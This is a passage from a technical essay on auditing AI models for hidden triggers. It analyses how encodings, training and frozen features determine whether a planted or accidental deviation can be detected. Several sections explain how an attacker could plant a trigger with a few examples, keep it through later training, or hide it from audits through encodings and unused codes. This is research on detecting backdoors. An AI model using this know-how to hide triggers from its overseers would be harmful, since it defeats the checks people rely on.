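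(1 + x₁)(a₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀),

whose coefficients a₁ to a₁₀₀ can take any values. The argument for two-valued models also fails, because it relies on uniform inputs.

### What a model learns about a frozen feature

The audit leaves the model's output at x₁ = 1 undetermined, and that output depends on the model's training. If x₁ was also frozen in the training data, many functions fit those data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns.

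Abbe and colleagues study this choice by training models on one part of the possible inputs and examining the functions they compute on the rest. They find that several kinds of model tend towards the *min-degree interpolator*. An interpolator is any function that fits all the training data. One interpolator ranks below another if it has less Fourier weight at the highest degree where their total weights differ. The min-degree interpolator ranks below all others, and there is always exactly one.

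For example, let the target be x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, with x₁ = 1 throughout training. Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit the data and have degree 2. The second is the min-degree interpolator, because it has less weight at degree 2.

The frozen feature disappears in this example because the min-degree interpolator never depends on a feature that was fixed in training, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*. If an interpolator contains such a feature, replacing the feature with its training value gives another function that fits the data. Among the terms that involve the feature, the replacement removes at least one of the highest degree, and anything it adds has lower degree, so the new function is better by the min-degree comparison.

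A model that learned the min-degree interpolator would therefore give the same output whether x₁ is −1 or 1. This is harmless if the reference does not depend on x₁ either, but if it does, the model deviates from the reference in a way that nobody planted, and an audit with x₁ frozen will miss it.

The size of this deviation depends on the influence of the frozen feature, which for a two-valued reference is the probability that flipping the feature changes the correct answer. Take the majority of three features, with x₁ frozen at 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator outputs 1 unless x₂ and x₃ are both −1. When x₁ is −1 instead, this answer is wrong exactly when x₂ and x₃ differ, which is half the time. The influence of x₁ on the majority is also ½. The earlier paper *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) used influence to characterise the error that networks make on a feature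 frozen in training. The match was not always close, and one architecture, the MLP-Mixer, had a higher error than the influence predicted.

Combinations that never occur in training can cause stranger errors. In another example from Abbe and colleagues, the target is again the majority of three voters, but voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The min-degree interpolator is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

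which has degree 2 instead of 3. It gives the right answer for every combination that occurs in training. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, the correct answer is −1, but the formula gives 1 if the third voter votes 1 and −3 if the third voter votes −1. The first output is the wrong decision, and the second is not even a possible result of a vote.

### Where the preference for low degree comes from

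Abbe and colleagues prove that this preference exists in three kinds of model. The first is a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which the input weights are random and training changes only the output weights. With n input features, a product of k features appears in a typical hidden unit with a squared coefficient of order n^−k, so products of more features need larger output weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it avoids high-degree terms when low-degree ones fit just as well.

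The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many hidden units and a growing number of input features, with a target that depends on only a fixed number of them. It also needs a suitable activation function (the nonlinear function in each hidden unit). ReLU, the most common choice, is too weak at expressing products of an odd number of features when that number is three or more. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU model on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen at 1. The model replaced the first term with x₁x₂, as predicted, but split the second equally between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. At x₀ = −1 those halves cancel, so the model outputs 0 for that term, while the correct value is −x₃x₄x₅ and the min-degree interpolator would give x₃x₄x₅.

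The other two proofs concern linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. These networks can only represent functions of degree 1, so the question is whether a constant part of the output ends up in the frozen feature's coefficient or in the network's own constant term. One proof covers diagonal networks with at least two layers, where each feature's coefficient is a product of separately trained numbers. The other covers fully connected networks with two layers, under a condition on the relative sizes of the initial weights. In both cases, the frozen feature's coefficient becomes negligible if the initial weights are small enough. Abbe and colleagues conjecture the same for deeper networks, and an experiment with four layers supports this.

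### Experiments with transformers

No such theorem exists for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so Abbe and colleagues tested them experimentally. They used a 12-layer transformer with bidirectional attention, which lets each position draw on all the others. The inputs had 15 features. They trained the network on every input outside the held-out part, then computed the coefficients of the function it had learned. They used three targets and repeated each experiment ten times.

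- The first target was the product x₀x₁, with no training input in which both features were −1. The min-degree interpolator is x₀ + x₁ − 1. For the missing combination it gives −3, while the correct answer is 1.
- The second was x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, with only inputs satisfying x₀x₁x₂ = 1 in training. On these inputs each product of two features equals the third feature, so the min-degree interpolator is x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. On the unseen half of inputs, the correct answer is exactly the negative of what this formula gives.
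- The third was a sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring features arranged in a circle, with no training input in which the first three features were all −1. The min-degree interpolator replaces only the product of those three.

In all three cases the transformer learned a function very close to the min-degree interpolator, with coefficients near zero for the terms that lower-degree ones could replace. For the third target, its mean squared error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The theory predicts an error of 64/8 = 8, because the min-degree interpolator is off by 8 on the one-eighth of inputs whose first three features are all −1. Penalizing the model for outputs that changed with the order of the features lowered the error to 0.95. The training data were the same with and without the penalty, so the difference in behaviour on unseen inputs came from the training procedure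 alone.

Other settings weakened the preference. A standard feedforward network with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the original high-degree term and its low-degree replacement. Larger learning rates increased the high-degree term's share, but it stayed below one half in the experiment that varied the rate. When the target was a product of four features and the input had no others, a transformer trained with one of the four frozen almost recovered the true product. When the researchers added a few irrelevant features, it learned the min-degree interpolator instead.

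The most relevant exception for language models involves causal attention, where each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers on products of two features out of 16, with one of the two frozen at 1. If xᵢ is the frozen feature and xⱼ the other, every fit that uses only these two has the form

(1 − α)xⱼ + α·xᵢxⱼ,

where α is called the leakage. The min-degree interpolator has α = 0, and the true product has α = 1. The table gives the average leakage over ten runs, with and without positional embeddings, the trained numbers that mark where each feature stands in the input.

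| Positions of the two features | Frozen position | Leakage without positional embeddings | Leakage with positional embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 and 14 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 and 14 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

When the frozen feature changes to −1, the formula gives (1 − 2α)xⱼ. With no leakage this is xⱼ, so the output does not change. With a leakage of 0.55 it is −0.1xⱼ, so the output almost vanishes. Two models can therefore fit the same data perfectly and still respond very differently when a feature that was constant in training changes, just because the feature is in a different position.

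The experiments use small networks and artificial targets, so they show a tendency that an auditor cannot rely on as a guarantee. Researchers are still testing how far it extends. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses four tasks from this line of work to study whether transformers follow the min-degree preference or keep the target's higher-order terms.

Chen and colleagues show that a model's design can also matter in another way: random features models that receive fixed combinations of the inputs, instead of the inputs themselves, prefer functions that are simple in terms of those combinations. Suppose a linear model receives only z = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and x₂ is 1 throughout training while the correct output is 4x₁ + 3. The only fit of the form a + bz is 5z, which equals 4x₁ + 3x₂. If the reference does not depend on x₂, the model is wrong by 6 whenever x₂ = −1, although no training example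 showed x₂ affecting the output. If the reference is 4x₁ + 3x₂, the same model is right everywhere.

The training data gives no way to distinguish these two references. Chen and colleagues state this as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any two targets that agree on the training inputs, the error averaged over all the functions that fit those inputs is the same. Any expectation about the unseen inputs has to come from knowledge of the model or the task.

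### A linear example of the effect of coding

Even the choice of number for the frozen value can change what a model learns. Consider a model with one feature,

b + w·x₁,

and train it by gradient descent to output 1, starting from b = w = 0. The feature is off in every training example. At each step, gradient descent changes b in proportion to the current error, and changes w in proportion to the error times x₁.

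If "off" is encoded as 0, every change to w is zero, so w stays at 0 while b rises to 1. When the feature first turns on, with x₁ = 1, the model still outputs b + w = 1.

If "off" is encoded as −1, the output in training is b − w. With a step size of 0.25, the first step moves b to 0.25 and w to −0.25, and the second moves them to 0.375 and −0.375. They approach ½ and −½, where b − w = 1 and the model fits the training data perfectly. But each step moves b and w by equal and opposite amounts, so b + w, the model's output when the feature is on, stays at its starting value of 0.

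Both models fit the training data equally well, and an audit in which the feature is always off would not reveal any difference between them. If the correct output is 1 regardless of the feature's value, the first model never deviates from it, while the second is wrong whenever the feature is on.

The result for 0/1 coding depends on w starting at zero. If w starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3, and the model outputs 1.3 when the feature is on. The same effect appears in Chen and colleagues' analysis of a simplified attention model, where the parameters for positions beyond the length of the training examples receive no updates and keep their initial values.

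With −1/1 coding, the one-layer model does not learn the min-degree interpolator, which would be the constant 1. This does not contradict the theorem of Abbe and colleagues for diagonal networks, which requires at least two layers. In the two-layer version, w is the product of two trained numbers, u and v. Each one's update is proportional to the size of the other, so if both start at 0.01 in absolute value, they change very slowly while b rises quickly to about 1. At the end of training, w is at most about 0.0007 in absolute value and the output when the feature is on is within 0.002 of 1, so the two-layer model nearly ignores the frozen feature.

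### Absent from the audit but present in training

So far, we have assumed that the feature was constant in both training and the audit. It may instead have varied in some phase of training and be constant only in the audit. In both cases, an audit that checks only the model's outputs on the audit inputs misses deviations that appear when the feature changes. But the model can learn a specific response to the feature from data only if the feature varied during training.

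A few training examples can be enough to make a model use parts of the input it would otherwise ignore. Chen and colleagues point out that having a few examples is fundamentally different from having none, and cite work in which a tiny fraction of long sequences in training greatly improved performance on long inputs. In their illustration, a model trained only on adding three-digit numbers may ignore any further digits, while a few five-digit examples force it to process them. By the same reasoning, an attacker may need only a few examples to teach a model a trigger.

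In the linear example with −1/1 coding, suppose one training example in 1,000 has the feature on, with a target output of 5. Gradient descent then approaches b = 3 and w = 2, which gives 1 when the feature is off and 5 when it is on. With a step size of 0.25 and all examples used at each step, the output for "off" comes within 0.01 of its target in 7 steps, while the output for "on" takes about 9,200 steps to come within 0.05 of 5. With enough training, the model still learns the response to the trigger as exactly as the ordinary response.

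Later training with the feature frozen again may not remove this response. If the later examples all have x₁ = −1 and a correct output of 1, the model already fits them perfectly, so gradient descent changes nothing and the model still outputs 5 when the feature is on. If the correct output is 0 instead, b and w both move to 2.5, and the output when the feature is on is still 5. With 0/1 coding, the same training would reduce that output to 4, because b falls from 1 to 0 while w stays at 4.

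When a feature is off in every audit input, an auditor who can inspect the training data, including data from earlier phases, can check whether the feature was ever on. If it never was, any response to it must come from the model's design, its initial weights or a direct change to its weights. If it was, the training examples with the feature on show what the model could have learned to do.

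## How the encoding changes the degree of the same trigger

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens and all are equally likely, the trigger "this position holds token t", for one particular token t, appears on one input in 65,536. About 196,000 random tests then give a 95% chance of finding it. The encoding doesn't affect these numbers, but it can make the trigger's degree anything from 1 to 65,535.

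### One token in four encodings

Since 65,536 is 2^16, a binary encoding can give each token its own 16-digit number. The trigger is then an AND of 16 conditions, one for each digit, so it has degree 16. A one-hot encoding instead has 65,536 features for the position, one for each token, and only the feature for the token present equals 1. The trigger is then the single feature xₜ, which has degree 1.

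In the binary encoding, every combination of digits stands for a token, so uniformly random tokens give uniformly random digits, and the bound of 2^-16 for degree 16 is exact. In the one-hot encoding, the trigger has degree 1, and the uniform bound would imply that it appears on half of all inputs, which is 32,768 times too high. The bound does hold for uniformly random settings of the 65,536 features, but such a setting turns on about 32,768 features at once, while a token turns on only one. Only one setting in 2^65,520 encodes a token, so the bound describes a distribution made up almost entirely of inputs that cannot occur.

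A one-hot position always has exactly one feature on, and a bound that accounts for this constraint gives the right answer. The older bound of Amireddy and colleagues applies to inputs with a fixed number of ones. For n features with a single 1 and a deviation of degree 1, it is 1/n, which here is 1/65,536.

Two more encodings show how much the degree can change. If the only feature is the token's number, the trigger is a polynomial in one variable that is zero at 65,535 other numbers. A nonzero polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, so the degree is 65,535. Language models normally use a learned table that gives each token a vector of, say, 1,024 real numbers. A polynomial of degree 1 in 1,024 numbers has only 1,025 coefficients, so unless the vectors are specially arranged, it cannot be zero at all the other tokens without being zero at t too. A polynomial of degree 2 has 525,825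 coefficients, which is enough to give every token any chosen value.

| Encoding of one position | Number of features | Degree of "this position holds token t" |
|---|---|---|
| The token's number | 1 | 65,535 |
| Binary digits | 16 | 16 |
| Learned vectors, not specially arranged | 1,024 | 2 |
| One-hot | 65,536 | 1 |

Working language models exist for more than one of these rows. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) trained 32-layer models with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. One version had a learned table, one received each token's 16 binary digits (repeated 64 times to fill the input), and one received recoded digits, each the sum modulo 2 of some original digits, possibly flipped. Their average perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next token, were 2.44, 2.36 and 2.39. Bochkov does not claim that any version is better,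 because each had three training runs and the spread between runs was about as large as these differences. So three models can learn from the same text and reach similar quality even though a statement such as "this model responds to token t" has a different degree in each.

### High degree without rarity

The binary example might suggest that a trigger of high degree must be rare. It needn't be. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever an even number of 20 particular features equal −1. The condition holds when the product x₁x₂…x₂₀ is 1, so as a function with values 0 and 1 the trigger is

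½ + ½x₁x₂…x₂₀,

which has degree 20. For uniform inputs the product averages zero, as Filmus shows for every product of features, so it is 1 exactly half the time. An auditor who knew only the degree would plan for 3.1 million tests, when six would very probably be enough.

A small change in the encoding removes the high degree. Replace x₁ with the new feature

y₁ = x₁x₂…x₂₀

and keep the other 19 features. This loses no information, because multiplying y₁ by x₂…x₂₀ gives x₁ back. The new features are also uniformly distributed, since each combination of old values corresponds to one combination of new values. The trigger is now ½ + ½y₁, which has degree 1. The cost falls on x₁, which used to be a single feature and is now a product of 20.

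Recodings of this kind, where each new feature is a product of old ones, correspond to invertible linear maps in arithmetic modulo 2. Tsang, Xie and Zhang (2015) note in *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials* that such a map only rearranges a function's Fourier coefficients among the possible products, so the number of terms stays the same, though the number of features in each term can change. The bound of 1/s for a deviation with s terms, which comes from the uncertainty principle, therefore still holds after the recoding. If the model and the reference each have at most 1,000 terms, their difference has at most 2,000, and about 6,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it, whichever of these encodings the auditor uses.

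Tsang and colleagues list a second kind of degree that doesn't change. It uses 0 and 1 for features and outputs, with addition modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Every two-valued function is also a polynomial in this arithmetic, but often a different one. The parity of 20 features is x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀, which has degree 1 modulo 2, while an AND of 20 features still has degree 20.

Working modulo 2 helps an auditor whose model and reference both answer yes or no. Their sum modulo 2 is 1 exactly where they disagree, and its degree modulo 2 is no higher than the larger of theirs. Amireddy and colleagues state the distance bound of 2^-d in a form that also covers this arithmetic. For the parity trigger, the bound is ½, which is the true value. The degree modulo 2 of a yes-or-no function is never higher than its ordinary degree, and it can be much lower. For example, a decision tree that checks the parity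 of some group of features at each step and answers after ten steps has degree at most 10 modulo 2, but its ordinary degree may be in the hundreds if the groups are large.

Other recodings change both kinds of degree. Suppose the trigger is "this position holds one of the chosen tokens", where the chosen tokens are a random half of the 65,536 in the vocabulary. In the binary encoding, about 99% of such triggers have ordinary degree 16. If the vocabulary is renumbered so that the chosen tokens get the odd numbers, the trigger is just the last binary digit and has degree 1. Renumbering can't lower the degree of a single-token trigger, which stays at 16 because the token is one combination of 16 digits in any numbering.

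### A rare trigger needs many uniform features

What protects the single token is its rarity. Suppose an encoding makes the inputs uniform on a cube, meaning that all combinations of its two-valued features are equally likely. Let a trigger have probability ρ, greater than zero, and let g be the function that is 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. If g has degree d, the distance bound gives ρ ≥ 2^-d, and rearranging it gives

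d ≥ log₂(1/ρ).

For one token in 65,536 this is 16. A trigger that fires on one input in a million has degree at least 20, and one that fires on one input in a billion has degree at least 30. So a rare trigger can have low degree only if the encoded inputs are not uniformly distributed, as with one-hot tokens. The converse is false, as the parity example shows.

For a δ-unbiased distribution the same step turns ρ ≥ δ^d into

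d ≥ ln(1/ρ) / ln(1/δ).

Both inequalities follow from the distance bounds without further assumptions about the trigger. The lowest possible degrees, rounded up to whole numbers, are as follows.

| Probability of the trigger | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One in a million | 20 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| One in a billion | 30 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
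| One in a trillion | 40 | 12 | 6 | 4 |

Along each row, the trigger stays equally hard to find while its lowest possible degree falls. The encoding changes only whether an assumption such as "degree at most 5" covers the trigger, not how rare the trigger is. That assumption excludes all triggers rarer than one input in 32 when features are uniform, but only those rarer than one in ten billion when δ = 0.01.

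The first inequality requires the whole cube, and small gaps are enough to break it. Bochkov's follow-up paper, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), tests models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters and again uses 16 binary digits, but for a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. These tokens fill three quarters of the cube, because the two leading digits, a and b, are never both 1. The expressions a, b and 1 − a − b therefore pick out the leading pairs 10, 01 and 00, each with degree 1. The other 14 digits add one degree each, so "this position holds token t" has degree 15. With uniform tokens its probability is 1/49,152, for which the inequality would require a degree of at least 15.6.

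The unused quarter also allows an undetectable deviation. The product ab has degree 2 and is zero for every token in the vocabulary. Bochkov suggests that an unused code could identify a new vocabulary entry. If a developer used the code this way, an input could trigger a deviation that no earlier test could have revealed.

Data compression can give a uniform encoding for tokens of unequal frequency. Suppose four tokens, A, B, C and D, are drawn independently with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and are encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111. When the codes are written one after another, the digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The trigger "the first token is D" takes three digits to check and has degree 3, which is log₂ 8 for a token of probability ⅛. Rarer tokens therefore get higher degrees.

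However, some ordinary behaviour becomes more complicated too. "The second token is A" is true half the time and has degree 1 in a one-hot encoding. In the compressed stream, the place where the second token starts depends on the first token. Writing the digits as b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄, the condition becomes

(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) + b₁(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃) + b₁b₂(1 − b₄),

which has degree 3. Making the inputs more uniform therefore strengthens the bound for a given degree, but it can raise the degree of the model and the reference.

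### Why the auditor has to fix the encoding first

Every trigger has degree 1 in some encoding. Given any encoding, we can add a feature that is 1 when the trigger T holds and 0 when it doesn't. The new encoding still distinguishes all the inputs that the old one did, and the trigger is now a single feature. Adding the model's own output as a feature likewise makes the whole model degree 1. A claim that a model has low degree is therefore uninformative if whoever makes it can choose the encoding afterwards.

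The distance bound still holds, but it guarantees nothing here because the old features determine the new one, which makes δ = 0. A cleverer encoding might make the trigger's feature independent of the rest, but that feature is on with probability ρ, so δ is at most ρ and the bound is at most the true distance. The whole guarantee now depends on δ, which an auditor cannot establish for such a feature by looking at data. A feature that is on once in a billion inputs will almost certainly appear constant in a sample of a million random inputs.

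A low degree does restrict what the model can do if the auditor chooses the features, and has grounds for a value of δ, before seeing the model. For example, a game might give each player 50 fair coin tosses. The rules make the tosses uniform, whatever model is later trained to play. If the model and the reference each have degree at most 10 in these tosses, no trigger can be rarer than one game in 1,024.

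Research on interpreting neural networks has run into a similar problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method for showing that a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, the researcher replaces the part of the state that stands for a variable with the value that part takes on another input, then checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The paper proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a map that passes this test exists for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

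Researchers trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, using the task of naming the person who receives something in a short story. The maps passed the test 100% of the time, although the models had learned nothing. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model. Evidently, the flexible maps were doing the computation that the test was meant to detect in the network. Similarly, an encoding chosen to make a deviation look simple can itself compute the trigger.

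The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. These limits offer an auditor little reassurance, because someone who knows the trigger can add it as a feature without learning anything.

### Tokens as features

An encoding must meet four conditions for the argument to apply. It must not depend on the model under test. Its features must contain everything that the model and the reference respond to, because otherwise neither is a function of the features and degree has no meaning. The model and the reference must both have low degree in these features, and each feature must stay uncertain when the others are known.

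One-hot tokens do well on the first two conditions if the developer fixes the vocabulary before training. Each one-hot feature is 1 when a particular token is at a particular position, and 0 otherwise. Two different features for the same position are never both 1, so their product is always zero, and the degree counts how many positions interact. Any function of a single token has degree 1, whether it picks out one token or 10,000. Renumbering the tokens, or replacing the one-hot features with other vectors that differ for each token, does not change this count as long as the degree is still measured in positions.

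The last condition also has a version for whole positions. Suppose each token has probability at least q at each position, whatever tokens stand elsewhere. Then a deviation of one-hot degree d that isn't always zero appears with probability at least

q^d.

The proof removes one position at a time. If fixing one token at a position makes the deviation vanish everywhere, fixing some other token there does not. Subtracting the first case from the second cancels all terms that don't involve the position. The difference has degree at most d − 1, and the second token occurs at that position with probability at least q. If no token makes the deviation vanish everywhere, the same argument applies to the remaining positions for each token separately.

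With 65,536 tokens, q cannot exceed 1/65,536. Even if the tokens were uniformly distributed, an audit for deviations that depend on pairs of positions would need about 13 billion tests. In ordinary text, q is far smaller because many tokens are almost impossible at a given position.

Binary digits avoid having one feature per token, but how uniform they are depends on the tokens. Bochkov points out that each digit is 1 for half of the vocabulary, but it need not be 1 half the time in real text. Suppose two tokens differ only in their last digit, and one makes up 1% of a text while the other appears once in ten million tokens. Someone who sees the 15 digits they share can guess the last one and be wrong only about once in 100,000 times, so δ is at most 0.00001. Renumbering the vocabulary so that such pairs have similar frequencies would help, but the digit may still be predictable from the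 surrounding words.

Special tokens can break the second condition. In one of the released models, the filler token that pads short texts has an all-zero code, so it shares its code with token 0 unless it is itself token 0. When two tokens share a code, a reference that treats them differently is not a polynomial in the digits.

### Embeddings and internal features

A learned table of vectors (an embedding) fails the first condition because training changes the encoding along with the rest of the model. Someone who wants to hide a trigger can reserve one of the 1,024 coordinates and set it to zero for every token except t. "This position holds token t" then has degree 1 in the coordinates, instead of degree 2 with ordinary vectors. The distance bounds for two-valued features also don't apply to real-valued coordinates, and the model receives only 65,536 different vectors at a position. An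 auditor does better to treat the table as part of the model and count tokens or digits rather than coordinates.

Alternatively, a developer could build the model without a learned table. Bochkov's binary codes stay fixed during training, and anyone can list them beforehand. Small models with fixed codes did not perform clearly worse, but in the follow-up, after training on 100 billion tokens, the model with a learned table correctly predicted the last word of a passage 47.7% of the time, against 42.3% to 44.5% for the four versions with fixed codes. Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference could be chance. Fixed codes also do not limit the degree of the network that takes them as input.

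Internal features are quantities that the network computes from its input, such as whether the activity at some layer points strongly in a particular direction. A model's behaviour may look simple in terms of these features, which makes them tempting to use, but the maker of the model under test has influenced them. Training might create a feature that responds only to the trigger. A deviation that depends only on this feature has degree 1, but the feature is off on practically all test inputs.

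An auditor could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which maps from internal activity to features are allowed, for example only linear maps followed by a fixed threshold. This restriction rules out maps that do the computation themselves, but it assumes that networks store features linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not stored that way.

If an auditor leaves out the features that don't vary on ordinary text, an input with the trigger and one without it may have the same feature values but different outputs, in which case no polynomial in the remaining features can describe the deviation. The reference must also be a function of those features. This is hard to guarantee when the reference is a rule about the text, such as "never reveal the password", and the features are whatever the network learned.

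## What has been measured in language models

Most measurements of how language models respond to combinations of words were made to explain single answers, but they are also relevant to the auditor's argument. Researchers take a prompt of n words and replace some of them with a neutral placeholder. Each word becomes a two-valued feature, shown or hidden, so the prompt has 2^n masked versions and the model's score for a given answer is a polynomial in these features. The masks are usually uniformly random, so this setting matches the assumptions behind the 2^-d bound unusually well.

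### Fits to masked prompts

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, fitted such polynomials to two models. They ran DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, on 160 reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 questions from each of two collections, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions involve counting or adding up facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions involve combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles. For HotpotQA, each feature was a whole sentence.

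With 1,000 features there are about 8 trillion products of five features, too many to try one by one. SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients add up in groups, then repeats the measurements with certain features flipped. If one coefficient dominates a group, the pattern of sign changes shows which features it belongs to. Kang and colleagues decoded this pattern with an error-correcting code that can identify products of up to about five features. The method took about 27,600 model calls for a 50-word prompt and 43,000 for a 1,500-word prompt.

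They then checked each fit on 10,000 new random masks. The table gives each fit's R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the fit explains, next to the R² of a fit with only single-feature terms.

| Data | Features per prompt | Average number of terms | R², SPEX | R², single features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
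| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For short film reviews, the classifier is nearly a low-degree polynomial. Fits using all products of up to two, three and four words reached 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. The evidence is much weaker for question answering, where the fits often leave a third to a half of the variation unexplained. The rest could come from products of many features, or from small low-degree terms that the method missed.

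Some of the terms contribute to mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. One of the terms that pushed it towards the wrong answer combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". This degree-4 term contributed to an error that nobody planted, and a random mask leaves all four words visible one time in 16.

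Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed about a tenth as many model calls. They fitted gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and then extracted the polynomial from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full fit. The method relies on a pattern: when a product of features has a large coefficient, smaller products of those features tend to have large coefficients too. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, they removed one feature at a time from the products with the largest coefficients, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller products were also among the largest.

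A trigger may follow this pattern too weakly to help, or not at all. The polynomial of an AND contains a term for every subset of its features, but with ten features each coefficient is only 1/1,024 of the trigger's effect, which is easy to lose among the other coefficients. A plain product of ten features has one large coefficient and no terms for smaller subsets, so the trees have nothing to build on. Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with ten separate products of five features each that the trees perform poorly on this second kind of function.

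Later work shows that interactions among many features are hard to rule out by sampling. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also start from trees in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, but add a correction estimated from the trees' errors. Their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, for one common measure of interaction among k of n features, their bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1). With 100 features, that factor is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for groups of five. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. A fit to a long prompt may lack large high-degree terms only because the sample was too small to estimate them.

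In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave models a list of animals and asked whether they preferred the number 5 or 7. Each place in the list could hold one of two animals, and the list was short enough for the researchers to measure every combination, so the following percentages are exact. For Qwen2.5-7B, single animals accounted for 87.3% of the variance in the log-odds of the answer, and adding pairs brought this to 96.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, single animals and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The prompts contain no placeholders, so the result is not a side effect of hiding words, but it covers only one trivial question.

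Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describe a prompt's effect with ANDs and ORs of its words, and report that 50 to 150 of them are usually enough. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 20 inputs per setting, with a few large interactions and a great many close to zero. But a short list does not imply a low degree. An OR of k words is

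1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ),

which is a single item on the list and a polynomial of degree k.

Lou and colleagues aim for a small error on every masked version of the prompt, not just a small average error. An audit needs this stricter approximation, but checking it takes a lot of computation, since a ten-word prompt has 1,024 masked versions and a 40-word prompt has about a trillion. When they compared pairs of models on the same prompt, interactions found in both models tended to involve few words, while those found in only one involved more. A trigger planted in one model would presumably be among the interactions found only in that model, for which low degree is a less natural assumption.

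### What random masks leave out

Even a nearly perfect R² shows only that the degree is approximately low, which leaves room for rare exceptions. The masked versions also differ from real inputs, because a uniformly random mask hides about half the words. For a 256-word prompt, fewer than one mask in a trillion leaves three quarters of the words visible, and the complete prompt is only one of 2^256 versions. A fit can therefore describe the model well on heavily masked text and still be wrong about the text that people send.

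Words missing from the prompt are a bigger problem. If the prompt doesn't contain a certain password, none of its masked versions do either. The feature for that password never varies, so the fitted polynomial is the same whether or not the model has a trigger on that password. More prompts bring in more words, but each fit covers only combinations of words from its own prompt. If one review contains "harbour" and another contains "violet", the two fits don't determine what the model does when both words appear together.

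Finally, the studies measure scores, while a reference usually specifies answers. Suppose a model sums the values of 101 words, each −1 or 1, and answers yes if the total is positive. The score has degree 1, but the answer is the majority of the 101 values and has degree 101. An auditor could keep the low degree by comparing scores instead of answers, but would then need a reference that gives the correct score for every input.

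### How often internal features are active

Under random masks, each word is visible half the time, but features in ordinary text can be far rarer. The best data on this come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe another model's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. If a feature is active with probability p on each independent test, about 3/p tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

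*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls features "dense" if they are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), features are active on 0.78% of tokens on average, because the design activates 32 of the 4,096 features at each token. There is also a long tail of rarer features. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a scan of a dictionary with 2 million features over 16 million tokens. The study sampled only features that fired at least 20 times in the scan, a much lower threshold of 1.25 activations per million tokens.

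| Frequency of the feature | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of one activation |
|---|---|
| 10% (threshold for "dense") | 30 |
| 0.78% (average in the text-to-speech model) | 380 |
| 1.25 per million (floor in the 2-million-feature scan) | 2.4 million |
| 0.19 per million | 16 million |

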